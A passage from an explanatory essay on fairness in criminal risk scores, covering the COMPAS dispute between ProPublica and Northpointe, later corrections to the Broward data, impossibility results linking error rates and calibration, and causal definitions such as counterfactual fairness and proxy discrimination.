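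They then ran regressions to predict new arrests, whereas ProPublica's had predicted scores. Before they included the COMPAS score, a Black defendant's odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times those of a white defendant of the same age and sex. Once they included it, the figure fell to 1.09, too close to 1 to rule out chance, and race added almost nothing to what the score already predicted.

ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently by race. In its data, high-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, while for Black defendants the multiple was 2.99. But the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Flores and colleagues reasonably thought that a sample of more than 10,000 people called for a stricter threshold.

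The rejoinder is less convincing on error rates. Flores and colleagues recommended calculating them at both possible cuts and said this gave a somewhat different pattern. But at the stricter cut, their false positive rates were 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, nearly the same as ProPublica's. They also objected that splitting defendants into two groups treats a probability as a firm prediction. That is a fair criticism of the word "misclassified", but Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were still more likely to have a medium or high score than white defendants who did.

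### An error that both sides missed

ProPublica released its data, and researchers adopted them as a standard test for new fairness methods. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) attributes much of this popularity to the habit of comparing each new algorithm on the data earlier papers used. Few of those researchers checked how ProPublica had assembled the data.

Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, found an error in ProPublica's data by plotting the assessment dates. The records stopped at the start of April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped the people in this group who had no new arrest, but it kept the 998 who had one. Without them, the two-year rearrest rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

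| | Black, ProPublica | Black, corrected | White, ProPublica | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after the error is corrected. The false positive rates could not change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the error did not affect that group. The false negative rates barely changed, because the 998 extra people had much the same mix of scores as the other people with a new arrest.

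Northpointe's figures were affected more. The company and Flores and colleagues had both used ProPublica's files without noticing the problem. After the correction, the gap in positive predictive value grows from about 4 percentage points to 6, and just over half of the white defendants labeled higher-risk had no new arrest. COMPAS also looks less useful overall. Its labels were right for 65.8% of people in the corrected data, while labeling everyone low-risk would have been right for 63.8%. (Such a rule would be useless for deciding whom to release, because it doesn't distinguish between defendants.)

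### Age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, criticized ProPublica's regression instead. Northpointe's guide gives a formula in which each extra year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. The researchers tested it by finding the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history and no other risk factors. If the guide were right, these minimum scores would fall in a straight line with age, but they fell fastest among the young.

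This matters for race because the Black defendants in Broward were younger, with a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. A regression that handles age badly can make an effect of youth look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each score, then tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Their best model had a typical error of 0.520 points without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are known.

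Rudin, Wang and Coker wrongly say that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published results use three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Their broader criticism still has force, because the middle band treats a man of 26 and a man of 44 as the same age. If Black defendants were younger within that band too, some of the 45% could be due to age. The researchers could not confirm their own reconstruction of the formula, since the real one was secret. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes Northpointe's response that the guide's formula was a "clearly informal description". The researchers took this as a sign that the company had transformed age in some way.

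Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule that uses only age, predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. The false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and the false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. These gaps are roughly half the size of COMPAS's, and the researchers say that a simple rule using age and earlier offences reproduces COMPAS's gaps in full. So a large gap in error rates doesn't show that Northpointe built race, or a hidden substitute for it, into the score. Whether a court should count youth against a defendant is a separate question, and the researchers mainly argued that people can debate it properly only when the formula is public.

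Secrecy also makes mistakes in individual scores hard to detect. The researchers found a man with 40 earlier charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, who had the lowest possible violence score. They suspected that someone had entered his record incorrectly, but had no way to check.

### Arrests are not crimes

Everyone in this dispute, including the later critics, measured reoffending by new arrests or charges, which depend on policing as well as on what people do. If missed crimes and mistaken arrests were equally common in every group, these errors would make the score look less accurate without necessarily favouring any group. But if policing differs by race, the errors can prevent the test that Northpointe relied on from detecting a bias.

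Suppose 45% of the people with a certain score are arrested again in each of two groups, so the score passes the test. Now suppose police catch 90% of the people who reoffend in the first group but only 75% in the second, and never arrest an innocent person. Then 50% of the people with that score in the first group reoffended, compared with 60% in the second. The score exaggerates the first group's risk relative to the second's, and no analysis of arrest records would reveal this.

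ProPublica's false positive rates have the same weakness. A defendant of either race who had a high score and committed another crime without being caught appears in the table as a false positive. If police miss one group's crimes more often than the other's, the published gap between Black and white defendants could be too large or too small. The Broward data contain no independent measure of crime, so they can't show whether the gap is distorted or by how much.

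Flores and colleagues acknowledged that new arrests are a limited measure and that policing may be biased. But they also described the racial difference in scores as mostly reflecting "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism", which is more than arrest data can show. Counting convictions would help somewhat, because a conviction requires more evidence than an arrest, but it would still depend on the police having caught someone. Rudin and colleagues agreed with the researcher Sarah Desmarais that convictions are a better basis for risk scores, though they lacked complete conviction records for Broward.

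### What each side meant by "biased"

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because Black defendants who had no recorded new offense were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher risk. Northpointe and the criminologists called it unbiased because people with similar scores had similar rates of new arrest, whatever their race. Both findings broadly hold for the same 7,214 people, and other researchers soon proved that the two standards usually conflict when base rates differ between groups.

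ProPublica also used the word in a second sense when it reported that Black defendants scored higher than white defendants with similar records. That sense is closer to the question Loomis raised about his gender. But the finding came from a regression, which compares different people who match on a few recorded facts. It can't show what one defendant's score would have been had he been white. Later researchers tried to answer that question with causal models of the same data.

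## Why both sides could be right, and what statistics could not settle

ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive values are calculated from the same four counts for each group of defendants, so they are not independent. Chouldechova worked out the equation that connects them and used it to explain how COMPAS could do well on Northpointe's test and badly on ProPublica's.

### The equation behind both tests

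In a group of N people with a base rate of p, pN have a new arrest and (1 − p)N do not. FPR stands for the false positive rate, FNR for the false negative rate and PPV for the positive predictive value.

1. A share FNR of the people with a new arrest got the low-risk label. The rest, pN × (1 − FNR) people, correctly got the high-risk label.
2. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. If 75% of the high-risk labels are right, for example, there is one wrong label for every three right ones. The number of false positives is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
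3. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate. N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is pure arithmetic, so it holds for any high-risk label, whether a formula or a judge assigned it. With the figures from ProPublica's tables, it gives:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 0.51 | 0.39 |
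| PPV | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| FNR | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| p / (1 − p) | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| (1 − PPV) / PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| FPR, the product of the last three | 0.44 | 0.23 |

ProPublica's raw counts give 44.8% and 23.5%, and the small differences come from rounding.

The false positive rate for Black defendants was about 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The base rates contribute a factor of about 1.6 to this ratio and the false negative rates a factor of about 1.4. The predictive values lower the ratio slightly, with a factor of 0.85.

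If a score meets Northpointe's standard exactly, with the same PPV for both groups, but the base rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups unless the high-risk label is always right. For example, with a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, Broward's base rates would produce false positive rates of 42% and 26%.

Equalising the error rates instead would make the score fail Northpointe's test. Suppose both groups had the rates ProPublica found for all defendants together, an FPR of 32% and an FNR of 37%. The higher-risk label would then be right for 67% of the Black defendants who received it, but only 56% of the white defendants who did. White defendants with that label could fairly complain that it exaggerated their risk relative to that of Black defendants with the same label.

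Chouldechova finds that if the predictive values stayed equal and the Black false positive rate came down to the white one, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%. The score would then miss most of the Black defendants who reoffend. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ, since even a small difference makes many more combinations of error rates possible. A court therefore has to choose between the standards if it insists on exact equality, but has some room for compromise if it accepts moderate gaps.

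### The same conflict without a threshold

Chouldechova's equation applies to labels, so one might hope to avoid the conflict by giving judges the scores and dropping the labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan ruled this out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered scores that are meant as probabilities and set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people in either group with a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
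- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions adapt ProPublica's standard to scores. The theorem is that no score can meet all three conditions unless everyone's outcome can be predicted with certainty or the two groups have equal base rates.

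The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Under the balance conditions, both groups have the same *x* and *y*. Under calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome, since ten people with a score of 0.7 add 7 to the total and include 7 people with the outcome. Dividing by the size of the group gives:

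(1 − p) × *x* + p × *y* = p

If *y* is 0.6, *x* must be 0.4 for a group with a base rate of 50% and about 0.27 for a group with a base rate of 40%, so the two groups can't share both averages. Groups with different base rates can have the same *x* and *y* only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction.

Both exceptions are of little practical help. Nobody can predict arrests perfectly. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but do not guarantee it, and the simplest score that meets them gives everyone the same number, which is useless for telling people apart. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much either, because the researchers also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

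The theorem applies both to formulas and to human judges who estimate probabilities, and it holds whether or not the score uses race. Kleinberg and his co-authors did not recommend one condition over the others.

### Different risks or different treatment?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal error rates may be poor evidence of discrimination if they follow from unequal base rates. They expect error rates to differ whenever a score accurately captures each person's risk and the groups have different distributions of risk.

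Suppose a court knew every defendant's true chance of a new arrest. Group A has 50 people with a 20% chance and 50 with a 60% chance. Group B has 80 people with a 20% chance and 20 with a 60% chance. The court labels everyone above 50% high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60, or 33% | 8 of 72, or 11% |
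| False negative rate | 10 of 40, or 25% | 16 of 28, or 57% |

The pattern is much like the one in Broward, even though the court estimated everyone's risk correctly and treated people with the same risk identically. Group A has a higher false positive rate because more of its members are above the line, and 40% of the people above the line are not arrested again.

Even equal base rates would not guarantee equal error rates. If all 100 people in a group C had a 40% chance of a new arrest, the group would have the same base rate as group A, but nobody would be above the line, so its false positive rate would be zero. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, using simulated groups with the same average risk but different spreads of risk.

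This shows that the Broward gap could arise without discrimination, but not that it did. Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the figure to 1.7. These factors account for part of the gap, and the rest could reflect other differences in risk or a flaw in the score.

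Meeting Northpointe's standard doesn't prove the absence of discrimination either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In his county, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and he detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. He uses criminal records to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. His scores are calibrated and he applies one threshold to everyone, yet he detains only Black defendants. The scores and outcomes would look the same whether the people in Group C above had identical risks or someone had chosen to ignore their records.

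The researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had built a risk score this way on purpose. But carelessness about which facts to include can have the same effect.

### Where the base rates come from

The defence based on base rates also assumes that those rates are free of bias, although they count arrests rather than crimes. Castro points out in *Just Machines* that Black people get arrested much more often than white people for many types of crime that both commit at similar rates. Police also leave many crimes unsolved. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that they cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

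Unequal policing would have to be quite severe to explain the whole difference in rearrest rates in Broward. In Barenstein's corrected data, 43% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants had a new arrest. If 60% of each group had really reoffended, police would have had to catch about 72% of the Black reoffenders but only 50% of the white ones. A gap that large is possible for minor offences such as drug use, where Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that arrest rates differ by race for the same conduct.

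Bias in arrests is less plausible for serious violence. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite Skeem and Lowenkamp, who found that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences roughly matches victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. ProPublica found a similar gap in false positive rates for the violence score, so biased arrests for minor crimes after the assessment probably don't fully explain the gaps. Biased arrests before the assessment could still affect the violence score through the defendant's record.

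Better crime data would not answer another version of the objection. Suppose the difference in reoffending is real, but exists because discrimination in housing, schools and jobs left one group poorer. An accurate score would then turn the effects of that discrimination into longer detention for defendants from that group. Some people will think that a court concerned with public safety has to act on a defendant's risk whatever its cause, and others that the state shouldn't punish people further for disadvantages it helped to create. Neither the equation nor the theorem can settle this disagreement, because both treat p as a given number.

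### What equal error rates would cost in Broward

A court could decide to remove the gap, whatever its source. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what that would do, using 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. They trained a model to predict arrests for violent crime within two years without using race. It ranked pairs of defendants correctly 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS.

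They then compared several rules that each detained 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high. The safest rule, which detains everyone above a single risk threshold, would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for violence, it would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

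Equalising these rates requires a different threshold for each race. For each requirement, the researchers looked for the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime:

| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of earlier convictions | 10% | 4% |

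"Low-risk" defendants here are those the single-threshold rule would have released. Because the number of jail places is fixed, detaining a low-risk defendant means releasing a riskier one. The increase in violent crime is relative to what released defendants would commit under the single-threshold rule.

These estimates of what hypothetical rules would have done depend on several assumptions. The researchers counted all violent crimes as equally bad, and detention as equally bad for everyone. They counted violence over two years, although detention before trial ends with the trial. They also kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had a new violent arrest, the same kind of selection that Barenstein later criticised. This probably overstates how common violent arrests were, though it may not change the percentages much. A county that detained fewer people, or supervised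 them in the community instead, would face a different trade-off.

Even so, if the risk estimates are accurate, any departure from a single threshold means detaining some people who are less dangerous than others who go free. It also means treating people with the same risk differently because of their race, which US courts subject to their strictest form of review. In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill that would have required pretrial scores to have equal error rates across groups, but it never passed, according to the expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues.

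The case for accepting such a loss is stronger when it falls on whoever makes the predictions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, applied a similar requirement to credit scores. They estimated that a lender that equalised both error rates across racial groups would keep about 80% of its maximum profit. A lender that only gave people who would repay the same chance of a loan in every group would keep about 93%. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in the lender bearing the loss, because it can recover the profit by learning to predict better for the groups it understands least. In Broward, the harm would fall mainly on crime victims and on the low-risk people in jail, who can't improve the score.

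### Two explanations for the same numbers

The statistics described so far leave open whether a gap comes from discrimination. Hardt and colleagues proved that any test using only people's group, score and outcome has a similar limit. They constructed two situations in which a score works in very different ways but every statistic based on those three facts is identical, so no such test can distinguish between them.

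Their proof uses bell curves, but a simplified version uses only a few whole numbers. In this version, a red group and a blue group have 160 people each, and 120 red people and 40 blue people are arrested again.

In the *record story*, being red or blue directly affects a person's chance of a new arrest. The court also knows who has a criminal record. In both groups, 75% of people with a new arrest have a record, compared with 25% of people without a new arrest. The most accurate score uses both the record and the group. Among people with a record, it gives a red person 90% and a blue person 50%.

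In the *income story*, a person's chance of a new arrest depends only on income. It is 90% for people with low incomes, 50% for those in the middle and 10% for those with high incomes. Red people tend to be poorer. The most accurate score uses income and ignores the group.

| Group | Score | People | New arrests | Who they are in the record story | Who they are in the income story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
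| Red | 90% | 100 | 90 | People with a record | People with low incomes |
| Red | 50% | 60 | 30 | People with no record | People with middle incomes |
| Blue | 50% | 60 | 30 | People with a record | People with middle incomes |
| Blue | 10% | 100 | 10 | People with no record | People with high incomes |

The first four columns are the same in both stories, and so is every statistic calculated from them. The score is calibrated, since in each group half of the people who score 50% are arrested again. If the court labels everyone above 50% as high-risk, the false positive rate is 25% for red people (10 of 40) and zero for blue people. In both stories, ProPublica would object to the score and Northpointe would defend it. But in the record story the court raises people's scores for being red, while in the income story it treats red and blue people with the same income alike.

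The obvious way to equalise the error rates also means something different in each story, because it removes group membership from the court's decision in the record story and introduces it in the income story. Suppose the court labels red people who score 90% and blue people who score 50% as high-risk. The false positive and false negative rates are then 25% in both groups. In the record story, the court now labels everyone with a record as high-risk, regardless of group, which seems like an improvement. In the income story, it labels middle-income blue people as high-risk and middle-income red people as low-risk, although they are equally likely to be arrested again.

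More columns of data wouldn't necessarily show which story is true. Suppose the file listed everyone's group, record and income, and the people in each row of the table fitted both descriptions, so that the red people with records were also the ones with low incomes. The file would still be consistent with either story. To choose between them, someone has to know or assume what causes what, for example whether a low income leads to arrests or is merely correlated with being red and having a record. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat unequal error rates as a reason to investigate further. In their view, a test that compares error rates can't prove that a score is fair or unfair.

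This is a strong argument for considering causes, and researchers soon began writing such causal stories as structural causal models, which are sets of equations describing how each variable arises. But the proof shows only that certain information is missing, not that anyone can obtain it, so a causal test may still not work. Nobody can randomly assign people a race and observe what happens to their incomes and arrests, so the causal story has to rest on both other research and assumptions. A researcher who assumes the wrong story will reach the wrong conclusion about fairness, even if that story fits the court's records perfectly.

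Some critics doubt that causal definitions of fairness would be satisfactory even with the right causal model. Castro argues that counterfactual fairness, like equal error rates and calibration, only checks whether a rule treats groups alike, and that a rule can pass this check and still be unjust. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue that causal definitions can lead to bad policies, such as a college admissions rule that produces a class both less diverse and less well prepared than another rule would.

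The income example also shows why knowing the causes may not settle the matter. Suppose red people are poorer because employers discriminate against them. A red person would then probably have had a higher income, and so a lower score, if he had been blue. If a fair score must stay the same when his group changes, the income-based score fails, and so does the score that uses his group directly. Anyone who approves only the income-based score must decide that it is acceptable for a person's group to affect the score through income but not in other ways.

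## Counterfactual fairness, 2017

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed that a person's group should not affect a prediction by any route, including indirect ones such as income. Their test compares the prediction a person received with the one the same person would have received as a member of another group. Nobody can observe that second prediction, so the researchers calculate it from a structural causal model. Such models are sets of equations that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had developed as a general tool for reasoning about cause and effect.

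### Causes written as equations

A structural causal model contains observed variables and background variables. Observed variables are recorded facts about a person, such as their group and number of arrests. Background variables represent everything that affects those facts but is not explained by the model, such as temperament or luck. An equation for each observed variable determines its value from its causes.

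A very small model is enough to show how this works. Let A be 1 for members of a group that the police watch heavily and 0 for everyone else. Let U be a person's conduct, measured by the number of arrests it would lead to under ordinary policing, and let X be the number of arrests on record:

X = U + 2A

The equation describes causation in one direction only. Heavier policing adds two arrests to a person's record, but deleting them would not change how the police treat the group. Researchers draw such a model as a graph, here with one arrow from A to X and another from U to X. Any variable that can be reached from A by following one or more arrows is a descendant of A, so X is a descendant and U is not.

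An intervention replaces one of the equations with a fixed value, as an experiment does when it assigns a treatment. Setting A to 0 for everyone would mean ending the heavy policing, and it would lower the watched group's average record by two arrests. A counterfactual is about one person whose record already exists. Working out how many arrests a particular man would have had under ordinary policing takes three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction:

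1. Infer the background factors. A man with A = 1 and five arrests must have U = 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change the attribute. Set A to 0 and keep U at 3.
3. Recompute everything downstream. X is now 3 + 0, so he would have had three arrests.

In this model the record reveals U exactly. More often it only narrows the possible values of U, and the first step then gives a probability for each.

The answer depends on equations that data can't fully confirm. Suppose U is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 6. Under X = U + 2A, people in the watched group have between 2 and 8 arrests, with each number equally common. A rival model, in which X is still U for everyone else but is 8 − U for the watched group, produces exactly the same records. Yet a man in the watched group with seven arrests would have had five under ordinary policing if the original model is right, and only one if the rival is.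 The rival is absurd, since it gives the best-behaved people in the watched group the most arrests, but nothing in the records rules it out. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations are generally unfalsifiable, even for someone who could run experiments on every variable. They advise treating the untestable parts of a model as conjectures.

### The definition

Write Ŷ for the prediction, *a* for a person's actual attribute, *a*′ for any alternative and *x* for the other facts on file. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every alternative and every possible value *y*:

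Pr(Ŷ with A set to *a* = *y* | X = *x*, A = *a*) = Pr(Ŷ with A set to *a*′ = *y* | X = *x*, A = *a*)

The part after each bar is the evidence about the person. It is the same on both sides because they concern the same person with the same background factors. Only the protected attribute changes, along with whatever it affects. In words, a person's prediction must have the same distribution it would have had if their protected attribute had been different.

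Here are two possible scores for the man with five arrests:

| | Actual, A = 1 | Counterfactual, A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct, U | 3 | 3 |
| Recorded arrests, X | 5 | 3 |
| A score of 10X | 50 | 30 |
| A score of 10U | 30 | 30 |

The score of 10X fails the test and the score of 10U passes.

Fairness through unawareness gives the wrong answer here. The formula 10X leaves out A, so it satisfies unawareness, but heavier policing has already raised X. The court can't observe U, so to correct for the policing it must know the man's group and calculate 10U as 10X − 20A, which subtracts 20 points from everyone in the watched group. Two men with five arrests each then get scores of 30 and 50 because they belong to different groups, which a lawyer might well call disparate treatment.

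Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both colour and race isolates the aggression and passes the test.

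A predictor that uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute A always satisfies the definition. This follows from the three steps. Changing A and recomputing alters only A and its descendants, so the predictor's inputs and output stay the same. The converse is false. The predictor 10X − 20A uses X, a descendant of A, but still satisfies the definition because the two effects of A cancel out.

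This result has an odd loophole. A score could freely use a mother's race, because it is not a causal descendant of her child's race. "Counterfactual Fairness" attributes this to the choice of protected attributes and suggests adding the mother's race to them.

"Counterfactual Fairness" also explains why its test applies to individuals and not to group averages. Suppose a rule raises the scores of half a group because of their race and lowers the scores of the other half by the same amount. The average effect of race is zero, but everyone in the group can object that race changed their score.

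Counterfactual fairness changes what the score is supposed to predict rather than resolving the conflict between ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards. If heavy policing of the watched group continues, its members with a score of 30 will have more new arrests than other people with the same score. The score, 10U, would then fail Northpointe's test even though it measures conduct perfectly. Kusner and colleagues regard the conflict as irrelevant because they think a predictor should predict a version of the outcome free of the attribute's influence, but the conflict remains for a court that wants to forecast actual arrests.

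### When the attribute also affects conduct

So far A has affected only the police. Suppose that discrimination in schools and jobs has also left the watched group poorer, and that poverty leads to one more offence per person. Conduct, C, now has its own equation, and U stands for whatever else shapes it:

C = U + A

X = C + 2A = U + 3A

The man with five arrests now has U = 2 and C = 3. Outside the watched group, he would have had C = 2 and X = 2.

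| | Actual, A = 1 | Counterfactual, A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 10X | 50 | 20 |
| A score of 10C | 30 | 20 |
| A score of 10U | 20 | 20 |

A score of 10C would record his conduct perfectly, with no distortion from policing, but it still fails the test. Only 10U passes, and it gives him the score of someone who behaved better than he did. Adding A to a regression no longer fixes the problem either, because if a court somehow had data on true conduct and fitted it to arrests and group, the regression would reproduce C.

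Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. In one of their examples, prejudiced employers turn away qualified people, who then default on loans because they have no job. Even a perfectly accurate predictor of default would be unfair by their definition, because the defaults result partly from discrimination that the borrowers couldn't control. As with equal error rates, the harm from giving up accuracy is easier to accept when it falls on a lender than when it falls on crime victims.

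Removing the effect of policing while keeping the effect of conduct requires knowing how much of the 3 comes from each, which arrest records alone don't show. Researchers who split effects by causal route have tried this on the COMPAS data. The strict definition doesn't require the split, since U is X − 3A however the 3 is divided. But it still requires assuming that U has the same average in both groups, so that the whole gap in average arrests counts as an effect of A.

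### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from race, sex, earlier college grades and scores on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affect all the academic measures, so they had no observed predictors that were unaffected by race and sex. They therefore had to infer background factors, which they did in two ways.

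For the predictor they call Fair K, the researchers assumed that each student has unobserved knowledge, K, which raises college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. They also assumed that race and sex affect all three but not K. They estimated K for each student and predicted first-year grades from it alone.

Fair Add has no knowledge variable and makes a stronger assumption, that a student's result is an effect of race and sex plus an independent error term. The researchers predicted LSAT scores and college grades from race and sex and kept the differences between each student's actual and predicted results, which is the same operation as subtracting 2A from X. They then used these differences to predict first-year grades.

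They compared both with two ordinary predictors, using 80% of the students to fit the models and 20% to test them:

| Predictor | Inputs | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, college grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, college grades | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | LSAT and college grades after subtracting the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

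Fair K's error was about 6% larger than the full model's and 4% larger than the unaware model's. The errors measure how far predictions were from students' actual first-year grades. The researchers think those grades are biased, so some of the extra error is intentional.

To check fairness, the researchers assumed that the model behind Fair K was true. They used it to generate students' records with their actual race and sex, and again with a different race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex made little difference to either, because the fitted model had almost no effect of sex. The weight on LSAT scores was 1.1 for both men and women, and the weights on college grades were 0.93 and 1.06.

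Fair K was bound to pass this check, because the check uses the same causal model as the predictor. The researchers anticipated this criticism and replied that people usually evaluate causal methods by assuming the model is right and seeing how well the method works with limited data. That is reasonable for a first demonstration, which shows that the method is workable and loses only a little accuracy. Whether a law school should use Fair K depends on what K measures. Since the model makes K independent of race, it attributes the whole average racial gap in results to race and none of it to knowledge. If some students went to worse schools and learned less there, K leaves out that loss, so it is closer to what they would have known after a better education than to what they know now.

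"Counterfactual Fairness" names insurance, lending, hiring and predictive policing as motivating uses, and sentencing was not its main subject. COMPAS appears in the references, where a 2009 validation study of the software is the citation for crime prediction. The paper's criminal justice examples are about policing. One concerns a city that uses arrest records to decide where to send officers. Another analyses 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, using an unobserved variable called "criminality", and the researchers admit that this model has no solid theoretical basis. None of the examples involves school funding.

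### Resolving variables and proxies

Many people would object to removing every effect of a protected attribute. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues independently developed causal definitions that allow for exceptions. They start from a well-known dispute about admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than men. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and within departments they were admitted at a slightly higher rate than men. If sex affects admission only through the applicant's choice of department, and that choice is her own, the gap may be acceptable.

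The researchers call the choice of department a resolving variable, meaning one that the protected attribute influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if the attribute affects it along any causal path that doesn't pass through a resolving variable. If there are no resolving variables, any causal path from the attribute to the prediction counts as unresolved discrimination.

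Hardt co-wrote the paper, which returns to his two situations with identical statistics. In the red and blue version, if income is a resolving variable, the income-based score shows no unresolved discrimination, while the score that uses a person's group directly does. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that statistics alone can't generally detect unresolved discrimination either, even in the most accurate predictor. Their definition precisely distinguishes the two situations, but people still have to decide whether income should count as resolving.

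The paper also takes the opposite approach, which allows every effect of the attribute except those that pass through certain proxies. Here, a proxy is something that the attribute influences and that people have decided should not affect the prediction, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. This definition is narrower than the one that counts any informative input as a proxy. It also makes the causal question more manageable, because people dispute what it would mean to change a person's race, but anyone can change the name on a job application, as researchers have done in experiments.

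A prediction R shows no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to one value or another leaves its distribution unchanged:

Pr(R | do(proxy = *p*)) = Pr(R | do(proxy = *p*′))

The word "do" marks an intervention. Deleting the proxy from the file is enough only if the proxy has not affected the other inputs. Suppose an employer scores applicants by their past job offers. One applicant would have had six offers, but he lost two because employers associate his name with a minority, and one because belonging to that minority meant worse schooling. He therefore has three. Deleting his name leaves his score at 3, but adding back the two offers he lost because of it raises his score to 5. Under another name, he would have had five offers and needed no correction, so his score would also be 5.

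The same score fails the test of counterfactual fairness. If the applicant had been white, he would have had a different name and better schooling, and therefore six offers and a score of 6. Whether this failure is a flaw in the score depends on whether the employer should compensate for the schooling as well as the name.

The correction also requires knowing that the name reduces the number of offers by two. Comparing the average number of offers for people with different names would overstate this effect, because people with minority names also more often went to worse schools. Kilbertus and colleagues say that their approach depends on a valid causal graph, and they did not test the approach on data. Their definition of proxy discrimination has not become standard either. A later survey, *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), found some definitions based on statistics, others on causes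 and others on intentions, and concluded that the term has no single clear meaning.

### Building fair predictors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who want to use the 2017 definition have to estimate background factors that nobody recorded. A simple alternative is to average the actual and counterfactual versions of a person. The man with scores of 50 and 30 in the original arrests example gets 40, and would have got 40 in the other group. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a version of this approach while extending the definition to predictors that give a set of plausible outcomes instead of one. Averaging keeps more information than using background factors alone, but it still requires working out the counterfactual version.

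Ranks offer a way to do that without writing out every equation. *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a girl who scored 85 on a test but would have scored 95 if her family had treated her as a boy since birth. The paper's method would arrive at 95 if, say, 85 were the 80th percentile among girls and 95 the 80th percentile among boys. It then averages the two scores, weighted by group size, and trains an ordinary predictor on the corrected data. This works only if the background factors move results in the same direction in both groups, which rules out models like the absurd one with 8 − U.

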